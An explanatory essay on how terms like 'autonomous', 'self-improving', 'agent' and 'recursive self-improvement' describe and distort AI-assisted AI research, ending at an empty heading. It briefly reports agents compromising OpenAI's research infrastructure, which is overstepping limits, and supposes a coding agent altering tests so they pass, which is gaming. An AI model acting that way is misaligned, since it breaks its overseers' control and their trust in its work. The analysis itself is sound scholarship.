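# How media and industry describe AI autonomy and self-improvement, and what the language does to expectations

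## How AI systems are built, and what "autonomous" and "self-improving" can mean

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) now use their existing systems to help make the next ones. The companies, and the journalists who cover them, describe this work in a few recurring phrases, saying that AI "builds itself", agents are "autonomous" and models are "self-improving". A more technical-sounding term is recursive self-improvement (RSI), a process in which AI helps produce better AI, which is then better at producing the next. People disagree about how much of the work humans can still do for the process to count as RSI. Some writers expect RSI to lead to an intelligence explosion, an extremely fast rise in what AI can do. *Research acceleration* (2026), a September account of how ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI, uses AI in its own research, argues that companies should have to track their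 progress towards RSI in public. Without a clear definition of RSI, it would be hard to tell what such a rule requires.

The phrase "AI builds itself" could refer to at least four different things. It comes from the title of *When AI builds itself*, an essay by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. The first is who writes the code. As of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code that Anthropic was adding to its codebase. The second is supervision, which a KSL headline describes fairly exactly: *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. The third is speed, as the news agency AP (2026) reported in November that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. The fourth is the literal meaning, that an AI system designs and develops its successor with no human help. *When AI builds itself* defines recursive self-improvement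 this way and adds, "We are not there yet".

None of these facts implies the others. Claude could write every line of code while people picked every idea. A company could double its pace by buying more chips, with no help from AI. In Anthropic's case, the independent evaluator METR ruled out faster growth in computing power as the explanation. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's tentative estimate that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, and notes that the doubling applies to well-defined tasks. Ambiguous grammar can also blur these distinctions. In the headline *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026), "its" could refer to OpenAI or to AI. The article's first sentence makes clear that OpenAI is using AI to speed up OpenAI's research.

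### Models, agents and evaluators

A model is a program that turns an input, usually text, into an output. Its behaviour depends on its weights, billions of numbers used to calculate each word. Training software sets the weights automatically. It runs the model on a vast number of examples, measures how far each output is from the target, and adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. In the first and longest phase, pretraining, the target is the next piece of a text. In a later phase, reinforcement learning, software scores the model's attempts at tasks and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. After that, the company normally freezes the weights, so conversations with users do not change them. This matters for what "self-improving" can mean.

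A model that runs once produces one output and stops. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 research papers, reserves the word "agent" for a model that runs in a loop with tools and pursues a goal until it meets a stopping condition. The software that runs this loop, called the harness, includes the standing instructions, the tool definitions, any stored memory, and the rules for when to stop. If an engineer asks for a bug to be fixed, the harness passes the request and the relevant files to the model, which outputs a command, perhaps to run a test. The harness executes the command and feeds the result back to the model, and the cycle repeats. The model itself only produces text, so any action it takes passes through the harness.

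An evaluator determines whether one version is better than another. It can be a test suite, a proof checker, another model or a person. Chen and colleagues include an evaluator in their definition of self-improvement, since "better" has no meaning without a standard. If the evaluator measures only speed, a change that makes a program faster but its answers wrong counts as an improvement.

### How a new model comes about

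OpenAI describes AI research as a chain of steps that must all go right. Researchers design an improvement, write evaluations, build the infrastructure to test the idea at scale, catch bugs and unsafe behaviour during training, and merge the successful ideas into a core training run. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), a proposal from a research organisation that tracks AI trends, splits the same work into more than sixty tasks under six headings: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate.

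Agents do least in the first step, choosing a direction. OpenAI found in August 2026 that high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of what its researchers' agents produced, and Anthropic's essay reports large gaps between Claude and people in choosing goals. But agents are starting to do more of this work. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that OpenAI staff looked at a sample of the ideas behind the model GPT-6 Astra and credited those ideas to people. They said, however, that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped generate key pretraining insights for that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

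Agents have changed coding more visibly than any other step. Engineers at Anthropic now mostly direct and review the work, and human review has become a bottleneck as a result. An automated Claude reviewer also checks each proposed change for bugs and security flaws before it enters the codebase. The next step is preparing data, which means gathering and filtering pretraining text, and writing tasks with scoring rules for reinforcement learning. Models can generate some of this material too, but the two companies' accounts contain much less about data than about code.

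Experiments are mostly small training runs that test an idea with little compute before anyone uses it in the large run. Anthropic writes in its essay that Claude matches or exceeds skilled people at executing a well-specified experiment. The company runs one such test on every model it releases. Claude receives code that trains a small model and must make it run as fast as possible while still passing fixed correctness checks. It rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times the starting speed. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to reach four times the starting speed. Anthropic warns against reading the figure as a speed-up of real training, and people had set both the goal and the measure of success.

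During the core training run, agents watch for faults and help repair them. When a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs at Anthropic, an engineer gave Claude some text and access to the cluster. Claude tested one setting at a time and traced the crashes to a single debugging flag in about two hours, a job that would normally take two to three days. This is valuable maintenance work. According to Globaia's summary of its assessment, METR concluded that AI speeds up the work mainly by helping researchers and cannot yet deliver major advances in the core of training entirely on its own, although researchers described "signs of life".

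Once the weights exist, staff test the model's abilities and check for unsafe behaviour. Software does much of the scoring, often using another model. At Anthropic, for example, a Claude model judges whether Claude's coding sessions succeeded. People still decide which results to trust and whether to release the model. OpenAI's September account reserves for people the decision to scale, pause or deploy a system. That summer, the company paused reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks after a security incident. People make smaller decisions too. The Rundown AI relays a case from Anthropic in which Claude diagnosed, repaired and tested a broken data pipeline, then asked an engineer whether to put the fix into use.

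AI's share is therefore largest in the middle of the sequence and smallest at the two ends. Even when AI does a large share of one step, the whole process may speed up only modestly, an effect known as Amdahl's law. If a step takes up a fraction *p* of the total time and becomes *s* times faster, the whole process becomes 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times faster. For example, if coding took half of all research time and agents made it ten times faster, research as a whole would go about 1.8 times faster. Even instant coding could only double the pace. Both companies acknowledge this effect, and OpenAI expects the least automatable tasks to take up a growing share of researchers' effort.

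### Two senses of "autonomous"

In engineering, a system is autonomous when it operates without moment-to-moment human control. Epoch AI's proposed rating scale uses the word this way. The scale runs from 0, where AI adds nothing to a task, to 5, "autonomous", where AI completes it with little or no human involvement. At level 4, "leads", AI does most of a task from a broad request while a person supervises, corrects and approves. Anthropic has rated its own research on this scale. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) that, as of August 2026, Claude led about 26% of the work and did none of it fully autonomously.

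In an older sense, used in philosophy and ordinary speech, being autonomous means governing oneself by one's own aims. This is different from running unattended. A junior employee whose manager checks every email has their own aims but is rarely unattended, while a driverless metro train runs unattended all day on a timetable that people drew up.

An experiment that Anthropic published in April 2026 is a much more impressive example of unattended operation than the train. The company gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, which was whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Success meant closing the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the performance the strong model reaches when it trains on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97% of it over 800 cumulative hours, for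 about $18,000 of computing. They proposed hypotheses, designed every experiment, ran the tests and shared findings with one another. The method did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models, which limits the result's value as safety research but does not weaken it as an example of long unattended operation.

However, people had chosen the problem and written the rubric that scored the answers. Anthropic's essay calls this direction-setting the only meaningful role that a human played. That role is small when measured in hours of supervision, but it is nearly everything for the philosophical sense of autonomy, because setting one's own aims would mean choosing the problem and the standard of success. The agents did pick intermediate goals, such as which hypothesis to try next, but these served a purpose that people had set.

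Misbehaviour makes it harder to tell whether an agent is pursuing an assigned goal or one of its own. In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, which they had plainly not been instructed to do. But an agent can do something nobody wanted in order to reach a goal that someone assigned it. Showing that it had an aim of its own would require further evidence about what the behaviour was for and whether it persisted when the assigned goal changed.

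### Four things called self-improvement

Chen and colleagues complain that the research literature's vocabulary ("self-refine", "self-reward", "self-play", "self-evolve") conflates very different ambitions. Most uses of these terms have one of four meanings, which differ in what changes and how long the change lasts.

The most modest form of self-improvement is revising an answer. A model drafts a reply, critiques it, and writes a second version. The model's weights don't change, so the gain disappears when the session ends. The gain can also be smaller than it looks. Chen and colleagues cite a study of literary translation, across nine models and seven language pairs, in which revision mainly improved fluency, style and terminology and did less for fidelity to the original. They also cite an influential finding that, without outside feedback, models largely fail to correct their own reasoning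 errors and sometimes make a right answer wrong. Most newer systems therefore tie the critique to an external check, such as running the code.

An agent can also change its own harness. It might save a note on what worked, add a tool, or rewrite the instructions it will receive next time. Some research systems, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, rewrite their own program code. The weights again stay fixed, but these changes last as long as the files do and can accumulate indefinitely. This is the most concrete sense in which an agent "rewrites itself", and it is comparatively easy to check because a person can read the files and undo the edits.

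Training on self-generated data goes deeper, because it alters the weights. In the simplest form a model attempts many problems, an evaluator picks out the successful attempts, and a further round of training makes outputs like those more likely. The change persists in every later use of the model. Its quality depends on the evaluator, and so the method works well in mathematics and programming, where software can check an answer, and worse where nothing can. A model that trains on its own unchecked output may just become surer of its mistakes. (Some systems also adjust their weights briefly during use, and those changes typically last for a session.)

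In the most ambitious meaning, AI does the work of AI researchers to produce a successor. It proposes ideas, runs experiments and finds better algorithms, and the result is a new model with new weights. The older model may not change, so "itself" refers to a line of models rather than a single model. Chen and colleagues note that this kind of improvement compounds across systems, not within one. The gains last in the successor and in the code and knowledge used to build it. They become recursive when the successor is also better at producing the next model.

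Chen and colleagues found that nearly all of the 1,250 papers concern improvement against a fixed standard, with people auditing the results. A headline about "self-improving AI" could truthfully refer to any of the four kinds, from a chatbot polishing a paragraph to a laboratory handing over the design of its next model. Saying that AI merely assists researchers can mislead just as much, because agents designed 800 hours of experiments. The phrases may describe what the systems do, mislead people about it, or both. Comparing them with the technical record can show whether they have a factual basis, but finding out what readers come away believing requires testing readers.

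## How metaphors and double meanings carry claims

Someone who uses the phrase "intelligence explosion" makes a prediction, often without arguing for it. In *Metaphors we live by*, first published in 1980, Lakoff and Johnson (2003) offer a linguistic account of how this happens. They define metaphor as "understanding and experiencing one kind of thing in terms of another". Their leading example is argument, which English speakers describe as a kind of war in which people attack a position, defend a claim, and win or lose. Lakoff and Johnson ask readers to imagine a culture that treats argument as a dance, in which both sides aim for a balanced performance. An English speaker watching might not recognise it as arguing.

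A metaphor can bring in claims that nobody has defended. Money is a limited and therefore valuable resource, so people who talk of spending or wasting time also treat time as limited and valuable. Lakoff and Johnson (1980), in *The Metaphorical Structure of the Human Conceptual System*, call such consequences entailments. A metaphor transfers only some features. When people call a theory someone's brainchild, or say that it is in its infancy, they draw attention to how ideas begin and develop, and away from the fact that they can have a price. Lakoff and Johnson think that any single metaphor hides more than it highlights.

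Their evidence is mainly examples of how people talk, which are better evidence about language than about thought. Few people who "spend" an afternoon in the park are thinking about money. An entailment is therefore a conclusion that a phrase makes easy to draw, and only experiments can show whether readers draw it. Listing the entailments of a phrase about AI is still useful for checking whether anyone has given evidence for them.

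### Wishful mnemonics

Programmers can mislead themselves in a similar way. In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott criticised other AI researchers for using "wishful mnemonics", names for parts of a program that describe abilities the programmer only hopes it will have. His example, which Mitchell (2021) quotes at length in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, is a researcher who calls the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND". The computer would run the same instructions under any other name, so the name is no evidence of understanding. McDermott advised calling the loop "G0034" and then trying to convince somebody that G0034 implements some part of understanding. According to Ireson-Paine's short appreciation of the paper, McDermott admitted to the mistakes he was ridiculing.

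Mitchell extends the complaint to the names of tests. Researchers named a set of language tasks the General Language Understanding Evaluation. When programs outscored people on tests like this one, headlines announced that computers were now better than humans at reading or understanding language. The programs had beaten people only on a limited set of tasks, many of which they could pass by exploiting statistical shortcuts in the test material. Programs have become far more capable since Mitchell wrote, but it is still a mistake to infer an ability from a test's name.

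McDermott did allow that a name could be "proven innocent". Calling a piece of software a "self-improvement module" does not show that it improves the system, but the name is justified if the system then does measurably better on new tasks because of that module.

### What "explosion" assumes

The phrase "intelligence explosion" comes from I. J. Good's 1965 argument that a machine better than people at all intellectual work could design still better machines. The natural comparison is with a nuclear chain reaction, in which each atom that splits releases particles that can split others. The reaction dies out if each split causes, on average, fewer than one further split. It continues at a steady rate if the average is exactly one, as in a power station, and can explode only if the average is higher.

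The same arithmetic applies to AI that helps build better AI. Suppose, for illustration, that the first cycle adds 10 units of capability and each later cycle adds *k* times as much as the one before. After *n* cycles the total gain is 10 × (1 − *k*ⁿ) / (1 − *k*), or 10*n* when *k* is 1.

| Cycles completed | Total gain, *k* = 0.8 | Total gain, *k* = 1 | Total gain, *k* = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
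| 5 | about 34 | 50 | about 61 |
| 10 | about 45 | 100 | about 159 |
| 20 | about 49 | 200 | about 573 |
| No end to the cycles | approaches 50 | no limit | no limit |

When *k* is 0.8, the gains are 10, 8, 6.4 and so on. Every model is better than the last and helps to produce the next, so this is RSI, but the total gain levels off at 50. A company that shows its AI improved the next AI has shown that the gain in one cycle was above zero, which is not evidence about *k*. Anyone who calls the process an explosion assumes that *k* is at least 1 and, strictly speaking, that it stays above 1.

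Whether it does is an empirical matter. The philosopher Toby Ord sets out the opposing forces in his mathematical study *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Discoveries get harder to make once researchers have made the easy ones, and researchers who work at the same time partly duplicate one another's efforts. Both effects lower *k*. But a more efficient model raises *k* by supplying more research labour from the same chips.

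The value of *k* also depends on the choice of measure. Ord's example is chess, where programs have gained rating points at a roughly constant rate, so *k* is about 1 on that scale. But chess ratings are logarithmic, and each extra hundred points multiplies a player's odds of beating a given opponent by the same factor. On a scale of odds, the same programs have improved exponentially, with *k* above 1. A claim that AI's gains are growing is therefore incomplete without the scale used to measure them.

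None of this determines how long a cycle takes. With *k* at 1.1, ten cycles produce a gain of 159, which takes a decade if each cycle lasts a year and ten months if each lasts a month. Ord calls the length of a cycle the generation time, and argues that earlier models neglected it. Many of those models predict a singularity, which in mathematics means a curve that rises past every finite level before some fixed date. Ord proves that this cannot happen if the cycles have a minimum length, however fast the gains grow, because only a finite number of cycles fit before any given date and each adds a finite amount.

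A singularity therefore needs cycles that shrink towards zero fast enough that their total length is finite. If the cycles take 1 year, then 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, their total length grows without limit, and there is no singularity. If they take 2 years, then 1, then 1/2, halving each time, infinitely many fit into four years, and even *k* = 1 would give unlimited growth in that time. With *k* at 0.8, growth would still stop at a total of 50, though it would get there quickly.

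Ord thinks it very unlikely that self-improvement cycles can get arbitrarily short. An agent can rewrite its own harness in seconds, but improving pretraining takes months, and developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing machines could take decades. An agent that only rewrote its harness would probably soon run out of improvements to make. Ord finds it plausible that growth would speed up as AI took over the research, settle into a faster but steady exponential, and then flatten as capability approached some ceiling.

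This is not very reassuring. If AI made research ten times faster and changed nothing else about the curve, each year would bring a decade's worth of progress. Ord considers that potentially dangerous even though it isn't an explosion in the mathematical sense. Early measurements also wouldn't settle which kind of growth was under way. If monthly growth went from 10% to 20% to 30% and kept rising in that pattern, capability would never reach a singularity, though the early figures might look like the approach to one.

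### "Takeoff", "self" and "builds itself"

Writers also call the period of rapid growth a "takeoff". An aeroplane is either on the ground or in the air, so the word suggests that the rise begins at a distinct moment and that after some point nobody can safely stop it. Ord's sequence has no such moment, since the growth rate climbs gradually as AI does more of the work. Aeroplanes also level off, as growth does at the end of Ord's sequence, but "takeoff" draws attention to the start of the flight.

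"Self" implies that the thing doing the improving is also the thing being improved, as when a person takes evening classes. That fits an agent editing its own harness better than it fits a line of models. Ord deliberately uses "recursive self-improvement" for both cases, and for situations in which humans still do almost all the work. This broad usage suits a mathematical study, where the shape of the growth matters more than who produces it. But a reader who knew only the everyday meaning of "self" probably wouldn't guess that the term covers so much human labour.

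"AI builds itself" also implies, partly through its grammar, that there are no other builders. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* that in a sentence like "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France", the verb can lead readers to treat ChatGPT as a speaker with intentions. Similarly, "builds" makes AI the builder, and "itself" fills the place where the sentence might have mentioned the engineers who chose the goals or the factories that made the chips.

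This way of talking dates back to at least 1958, when the New York Times reported that the US Navy expected a machine based on the perceptron, an early neural network, to walk, talk, "reproduce itself" and be conscious of its existence. Anthropic qualified the phrase "builds itself" in the text of *When AI builds itself*, but readers who saw only the title would have missed the qualification.

### Strategic polysemy and the word "agent"

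LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026), in *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, give a general account of wording that suggests more than its users would defend. Polysemy means that one word has several related meanings, such as the mouth of a person and the mouth of a river. It is mostly harmless, but it becomes strategic when speakers benefit from the two meanings, perhaps because different audiences hear different ones or because the speaker can later deny one. LaCroix and colleagues coin the word "glosslighting", from "glossary" and "gaslight", for a version they find throughout AI. Someone gives a familiar word a narrow technical definition, benefits from the familiar meaning, and falls back on the definition when challenged.

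LaCroix and colleagues give "agent" as an example of a word with a double meaning. In everyday and philosophical use, an agent has goals, deliberates, forms intentions and can sometimes bear moral responsibility. Computer scientists use the word for a program that turns inputs into outputs, possibly in a loop. LaCroix and colleagues accept that this usage is long established and legitimate among specialists. The problem arises when companies use the word with the public. Google's public explanation describes agents as software that pursues goals, reasons and plans, with "a level of autonomy to make decisions, learn, and adapt". An engineer can read all of these words technically, but most readers will give them their everyday meanings. Journalists then write headlines such as "Who's to Blame When AI Agents Screw Up?", which treat software as something that could be blamed. If a critic objects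 that software cannot deliberate or be responsible for anything, the company can answer that an agent is only a model calling tools in a loop, even though it has already benefited from the everyday meaning.

The final step is the least well supported, because LaCroix and colleagues give no example of Google retreating in this way. They have better evidence for "reasoning". One paper popularised chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. Its title states that the technique "elicits reasoning in large language models", but its text explicitly leaves open whether the network is "reasoning", which leaves room to retreat from the title's claim.

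For LaCroix and colleagues, a term can be strategic without any intent to deceive, if people will foreseeably misunderstand it and institutions reward its use. Adding scare quotes or a clarifying footnote does not excuse the speaker. This is reasonable, because a word can mislead people whatever the speaker meant by it. But it also makes the thesis hard to refute, because it counts cynical speakers, sincere speakers and those who add careful footnotes all as confirmation. LaCroix and colleagues are also inconsistent about intent. They write that utopian and catastrophic talk about AI share an "end-goal", which is to generate hype in order to accumulate capital, but an end-goal seems to require someone who intends it.

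Some findings would still count against this argument. If ordinary readers saw Google's description and pictured a program in a loop, the misunderstanding would not be happening. If companies stood by the richer meaning when challenged, they would be making an ordinary claim that they couldn't deny having made. If plainly named products attracted as much money and press coverage as "agents", nobody would be gaining from the double meaning. One of the argument's own examples also fits it poorly. "Hallucination", the usual word for a model's fabricated statements, may suggest a mind, but it also draws attention to a defect, so a company that only wanted to impress people would be unlikely to choose it.

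The thesis also depends on the richer meaning being wrong, and this part has held up least well over time. LaCroix and colleagues describe agentic AI as mainly a new label for old designs, with a language model added and "minimal additional engineering". But the Claude agents in Anthropic's 800-hour safety experiment did something that earlier software loops could not. Much of Google's description is true of them in a fairly ordinary sense of "plan" and "adapt". The word "agent" can also suggest that such systems have intentions of their own or can be responsible for things, which is much more doubtful.

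"Autonomous" raises the same difficulty. Deborah Johnson and Mario Verdicchio argued in *Reframing AI Discourse* (2017) that calling machines autonomous leads people to credit them with something comparable to human autonomy. A machine that runs unattended then seems to follow its own wishes, and so to be beyond anyone's control. They used the term "sociotechnical blindness" for the tendency to overlook the people involved at every stage of designing and deploying a system.

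Operating unattended does not imply human-like autonomy, but the fear of losing control of AI does not depend on that inference. The agents that compromised OpenAI's research infrastructure did the same damage whether or not they had aims of their own. Clarifying the word "autonomous" would remove one bad reason for worry, but other reasons would remain.

### When metaphors and mental terms help

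Science benefits from metaphors, as LaCroix and colleagues acknowledge. In reinforcement learning, for example, the terms "reward" and "learning" helped carry a testable idea from psychology to computing and then to neuroscience. Early in the twentieth century, psychologists studied how rewards shape behaviour. Computer scientists later borrowed the idea for algorithms that learn from the difference between predicted and actual reward. Neuroscientists then found that these algorithms explained the activity of dopamine neurons in the brain, which signal the same kind of difference.

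LaCroix and colleagues think metaphor became more dangerous when AI gained a mass audience. They say that until the 1990s, language describing AI in human terms circulated largely among experts who knew its limits. They may be right about the scale of the change, but the 1958 newspaper report, which they also cite, shows that the public heard such language very early.

Mental terms can also be the most practical way to predict what a machine will do. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this approach the intentional stance, which means treating a system as if it had beliefs and desires and working out what it would sensibly do given them. Freire and colleagues give Dennett's example of a chess program. An opponent can't follow all its calculations, but can often guess its next move by supposing that it "wants" to protect its queen. They read the stance as a practical strategy that doesn't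 commit anyone to a view of what the program really is. Dennett himself went further and held that any system whose behaviour the strategy predicts well is a believer in the full sense. Most engineers who say that a program "wants" something probably mean only the practical version.

The intentional stance suggests that a fair test of the names that worried McDermott is whether they help people predict what a system will do in new situations. Mitchell objects to David Silver's remark that AlphaGo, the Go-playing program whose development he led, "thought it would win" late in one match. But AlphaGo calculates an estimate of its chance of winning, so Silver was describing something an engineer can look up. His remark would mislead a listener who concluded that the program was looking forward to winning. Mental terms can also give useful warnings. An engineer who supposes that a coding agent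 "wants the tests to pass" may foresee that it will alter the tests instead of fixing the code. The same engineer might miss this when thinking only of text generation and tool calls.

### "Autocomplete", "parrot" and "mere tool"

People who dislike the hype often choose humbler words, but these carry implications too. "Autocomplete" is a reasonable description of pretraining, but it also brings to mind a phone suggesting the next word of a routine message, which implies that the results must be trivial. They need not be, because predicting text well may require a model to work out a good deal about what the text describes. Freire and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers trained a model only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The model developed an internal representation of the board, and when the researchers altered it, the model's behaviour changed accordingly.

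The linguist Emily Bender and her co-authors introduced the phrase "stochastic parrot" to warn against treating fluent text as proof of understanding. Freire and colleagues explain the reasoning through an earlier thought experiment by Bender and Alexander Koller. In it, a very intelligent octopus listens in on the messages between two stranded people, learns to predict them, and eventually impersonates one of the pair. It does well until a reply depends on something in their surroundings that it could never observe. Philosophers still dispute this view of how words get their meaning, since on some theories a word's meaning lies in its relations to other words.

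A real parrot, however, mostly repeats what it has heard, and some readers took the phrase to mean that language models have no real abilities. "Parrot", like "agent", can therefore be read in two ways. A critic can use the word dismissively and, when challenged, retreat to the narrower point about understanding. The dismissive meaning has led people to underestimate what these systems could do. A machine that only repeats could never prove anything new, but AI systems now prove major theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. These proofs do little to settle the argument about meaning.

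In *AI is not an agent*, Margaryan (2025) defends the word "tool" against the historian Yuval Harari, who had told a television audience that "AI is not a tool, it is an agent". Margaryan argues that an agent must act with forethought and intention and be able to reflect on itself, which current machines cannot do. Margaryan also says that AI should remain firmly under human control. "AI is a tool" can express either the claim about what AI is or the claim about how people ought to treat it, so a reader who accepts the sensible policy can easily come to believe that the control already exists. Unlike a hammer, which does nothing until somebody picks it up, an AI agent can work for days and take steps that nobody requested.

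Even careful substitutes can mislead. Some researchers compare language models to libraries, which shows how much the models depend on text that people wrote. But Freire and colleagues note that a language model, unlike a library, rearranges its contents and produces new combinations of them. The "literal" descriptions that LaCroix and colleagues offer in place of loaded terms can also mislead. They describe "hallucination" as output that diverges from the training distribution, but say elsewhere in the paper that a made-up citation is a statistically likely output given that distribution. Under "introspection", they say that a model does not access its own internal states and only produces text that resembles a description of them. Researchers they cite tested this experimentally and concluded the opposite.

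## How the meaning of "recursive self-improvement" has changed

Histories of recursive self-improvement usually start with the British mathematician I. J. Good, although his argument is about machines that design other machines. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed people at every intellectual activity "could design even better machines". Good traced the text to talks in October 1962 and January 1963, in a note reprinted in flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*.

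Good thought people would need to know more about the human brain, or human thought, before they could build the first such machine, but his argument doesn't require the machine to understand itself. An engineer can design a faster engine without knowing how their own brain works, and the machine could likewise design a better machine without inspecting its own workings. Later writers sometimes describe the argument as if it involved self-modification. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, describes Good's feedback loop as one in which a system enhances its own capacity for design, whereas in Good's version the greater capacity belongs to the next machine.

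### Seed AI and the first use of the phrase

The idea of a self-rewriting program came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI. In September 1998, *SITE: Coding A Transhuman AI* (Yudkowsky, 1998) announced to a mailing list a half-finished online book with the alternative title "The Art of Seed AIs". The following year, he said on the same list that he had invented the term "seed AI". In *Re: seed AI*, Yudkowsky (1999) stood by a short definition of the term, an AI that understands its own source code and can rewrite it.

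A program can change its own code without understanding it, roughly as biological evolution tries random changes and keeps those that help. Evolution almost never finds two changes that are harmful separately but useful together, because both would have to occur at once. A designer who understands the system can plan both. Yudkowsky expected a seed AI to plan changes to itself this way, and to get better at it with each round.

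Sources disagree about when Yudkowsky first used the phrase "recursive self-improvement". *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* credits works of 2001 and 2007. Cunningham's (2026) collection of dated quotations, *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, gives 2007, as does an economics paper, *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). But the quotation that Cunningham dates to 2007 comes from a book chapter, *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, whose manuscript (Yudkowsky, 2002) already defined a seed AI as one "designed for self-understanding, self-modification, and recursive self-improvement". *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) opens by discussing "recursive self-enhancement" instead. The 2001 date could still be correct, because he published a companion work, *General Intelligence and Seed AI*, that year. The phrase therefore dates from 2002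 at the latest, and the idea of an AI that rewrites its own code dates from 1999 or earlier.

In the 2002 manuscript, Yudkowsky expected people to stay involved at first. A young AI would work on small parts of itself, using "clear-cut performance metrics supplied by the programmers". This is similar to the test in which Claude speeds up a piece of training code while passing fixed checks. But Yudkowsky reserved the term "true recursive self-improvement" for a later stage, when the AI had general intelligence and a good understanding of its own design.

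By 2008 the narrow meaning was well established. The AI safety researcher Simon Lermen, in *The Term Recursive Self-Improvement Is Often Used Incorrectly*, quotes Yudkowsky's description from that year, "rewriting your own source code in RAM", which means editing the program while it is running. Mahoney (2008), in *Is there a model for RSI?*, was stricter, excluding agents that receive outside information on how to improve and random changes selected by an external standard. That would probably rule out most current systems, because people choose the evaluator. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber had given self-rewriting a mathematical form in the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that may change any part of its own code once it has proved the change is beneficial.

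### Chalmers and Bostrom

Philosophers then returned the discussion towards Good's version. In 2010 David Chalmers split the argument for an intelligence explosion into premises that critics could dispute separately. In the passage Cunningham quotes, Chalmers uses "AI+" for AI of greater than human level, and "AI++" for AI at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. The premises are that there will be AI+, and that if there is AI+, there will be AI++. It follows that there will be AI++.

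The second premise needs the most support, and Chalmers supports it with what he calls a proportionality thesis, the claim that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If a machine that was 10% more intelligent were only 2% better at designing its successor, the gains would shrink with each generation and could level off, as in the case where *k* is below 1. Someone who rejects this thesis can therefore accept that AI will surpass people and still reject the conclusion. The thesis is about designing intelligent systems in general, so it covers both a machine that builds a separate successor and one that edits itself.

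Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* linked the phrase "recursive self-improvement" to the idea of an intelligence explosion. Bostrom wrote that an early AI "could design an improved version of itself", and that this process might continue long enough to produce such an explosion. By writing "might", he distinguished the process from its possible result, but later writers often dropped this distinction. The phrase "an improved version of itself" is less clear, because it could mean either an edited program or a new one.

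### The wider meaning of 2025 and 2026

Bostrom's usage didn't catch on widely among the people who modelled the subject, at least in the 28 works that Cunningham collected. The phrase or its abbreviation appears in the headings of only five entries: Yudkowsky's chapter, Bostrom's book, and three works from 2026. Between Bostrom's book and 2026, economists mostly wrote about "singularities" or "explosive growth". Cunningham selected the works by hand, so the count is a weak guide to how common the phrase was elsewhere.

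In 2025, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson wrote about a "software intelligence explosion", in which AI becomes dramatically more capable through better software, without more or better chips. It would begin with ASARA (AI Systems for AI R&D Automation), their term for AI that could do the job of any remote research worker at a leading AI company. Here an AI workforce improves the software it produces, which is very different from a program editing itself in memory.

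Later in 2025, Davidson and Tom Houlden defined ASARA more strictly, as AI that can replace every human researcher with 30 equally capable systems, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, for 900 times as much thinking per researcher replaced. A company whose AI only matched its staff one for one could meet the earlier definition but fall far short of the later one.

Anthropic's essay of June 2026 defines recursive self-improvement as an AI designing and developing its successor with no human help. This definition is broader than Yudkowsky's in what it counts as "self", but stricter about human involvement. It also does not require recursion. An AI that designed one successor without help would qualify even if the successor were no better at AI research. In that case, it would fail the older test in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015),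 which requires a system to get "better at getting better".

Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder who co-wrote the essay, defined two versions of RSI the same month in *Import AI 460* (Clark, 2026). In the "maximalist" version, an AI autonomously designs its successor, which Clark gave a 60% chance of happening by the end of 2028. In the "prosaic" version, AI companies begin to see a compounding speed-up in their own productivity. Clark thought Anthropic's data supported the idea that prosaic RSI had already started there, though not conclusively.

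Readers of the essay would therefore learn that RSI had not arrived, while readers of the newsletter would learn that a form of it probably had, even though Clark drew on the same evidence for both. The two statements are consistent, but a reader has to notice the change of definition to see that. Clark's main evidence, a large rise in the amount of code that Anthropic merges, is also not enough to show "compounding". Anthropic would need evidence that one speed-up was helping to cause the next.

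The phrase "erupted on social media" after Anthropic's essay, according to *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The title compares it to artificial general intelligence (AGI), the industry's older term for AI that can match people across most kinds of intellectual work. OpenAI wrote that it saw "early signs of recursive self-improvement" in current systems, and the Japanese company Sakana AI named a new research group the RSI Lab. The technology analyst Michael Spencer said that the latest very large early investments had gone to startups focused on the trend. That suggests the term had commercial value, though the article doesn't name the companies or give the sums.

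*RSI Is the New AGI* also calls RSI distant, but it defines RSI as a loop that, once started, continues forever, with AI systems overseeing and engineering their own improvements. It therefore contradicts OpenAI less directly than it seems to. Neither Clark's definitions nor Anthropic's requires an endless loop. A process that ran for five years without human help and then reached a ceiling would not meet the article's definition.

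### Whether automated research is the same thing

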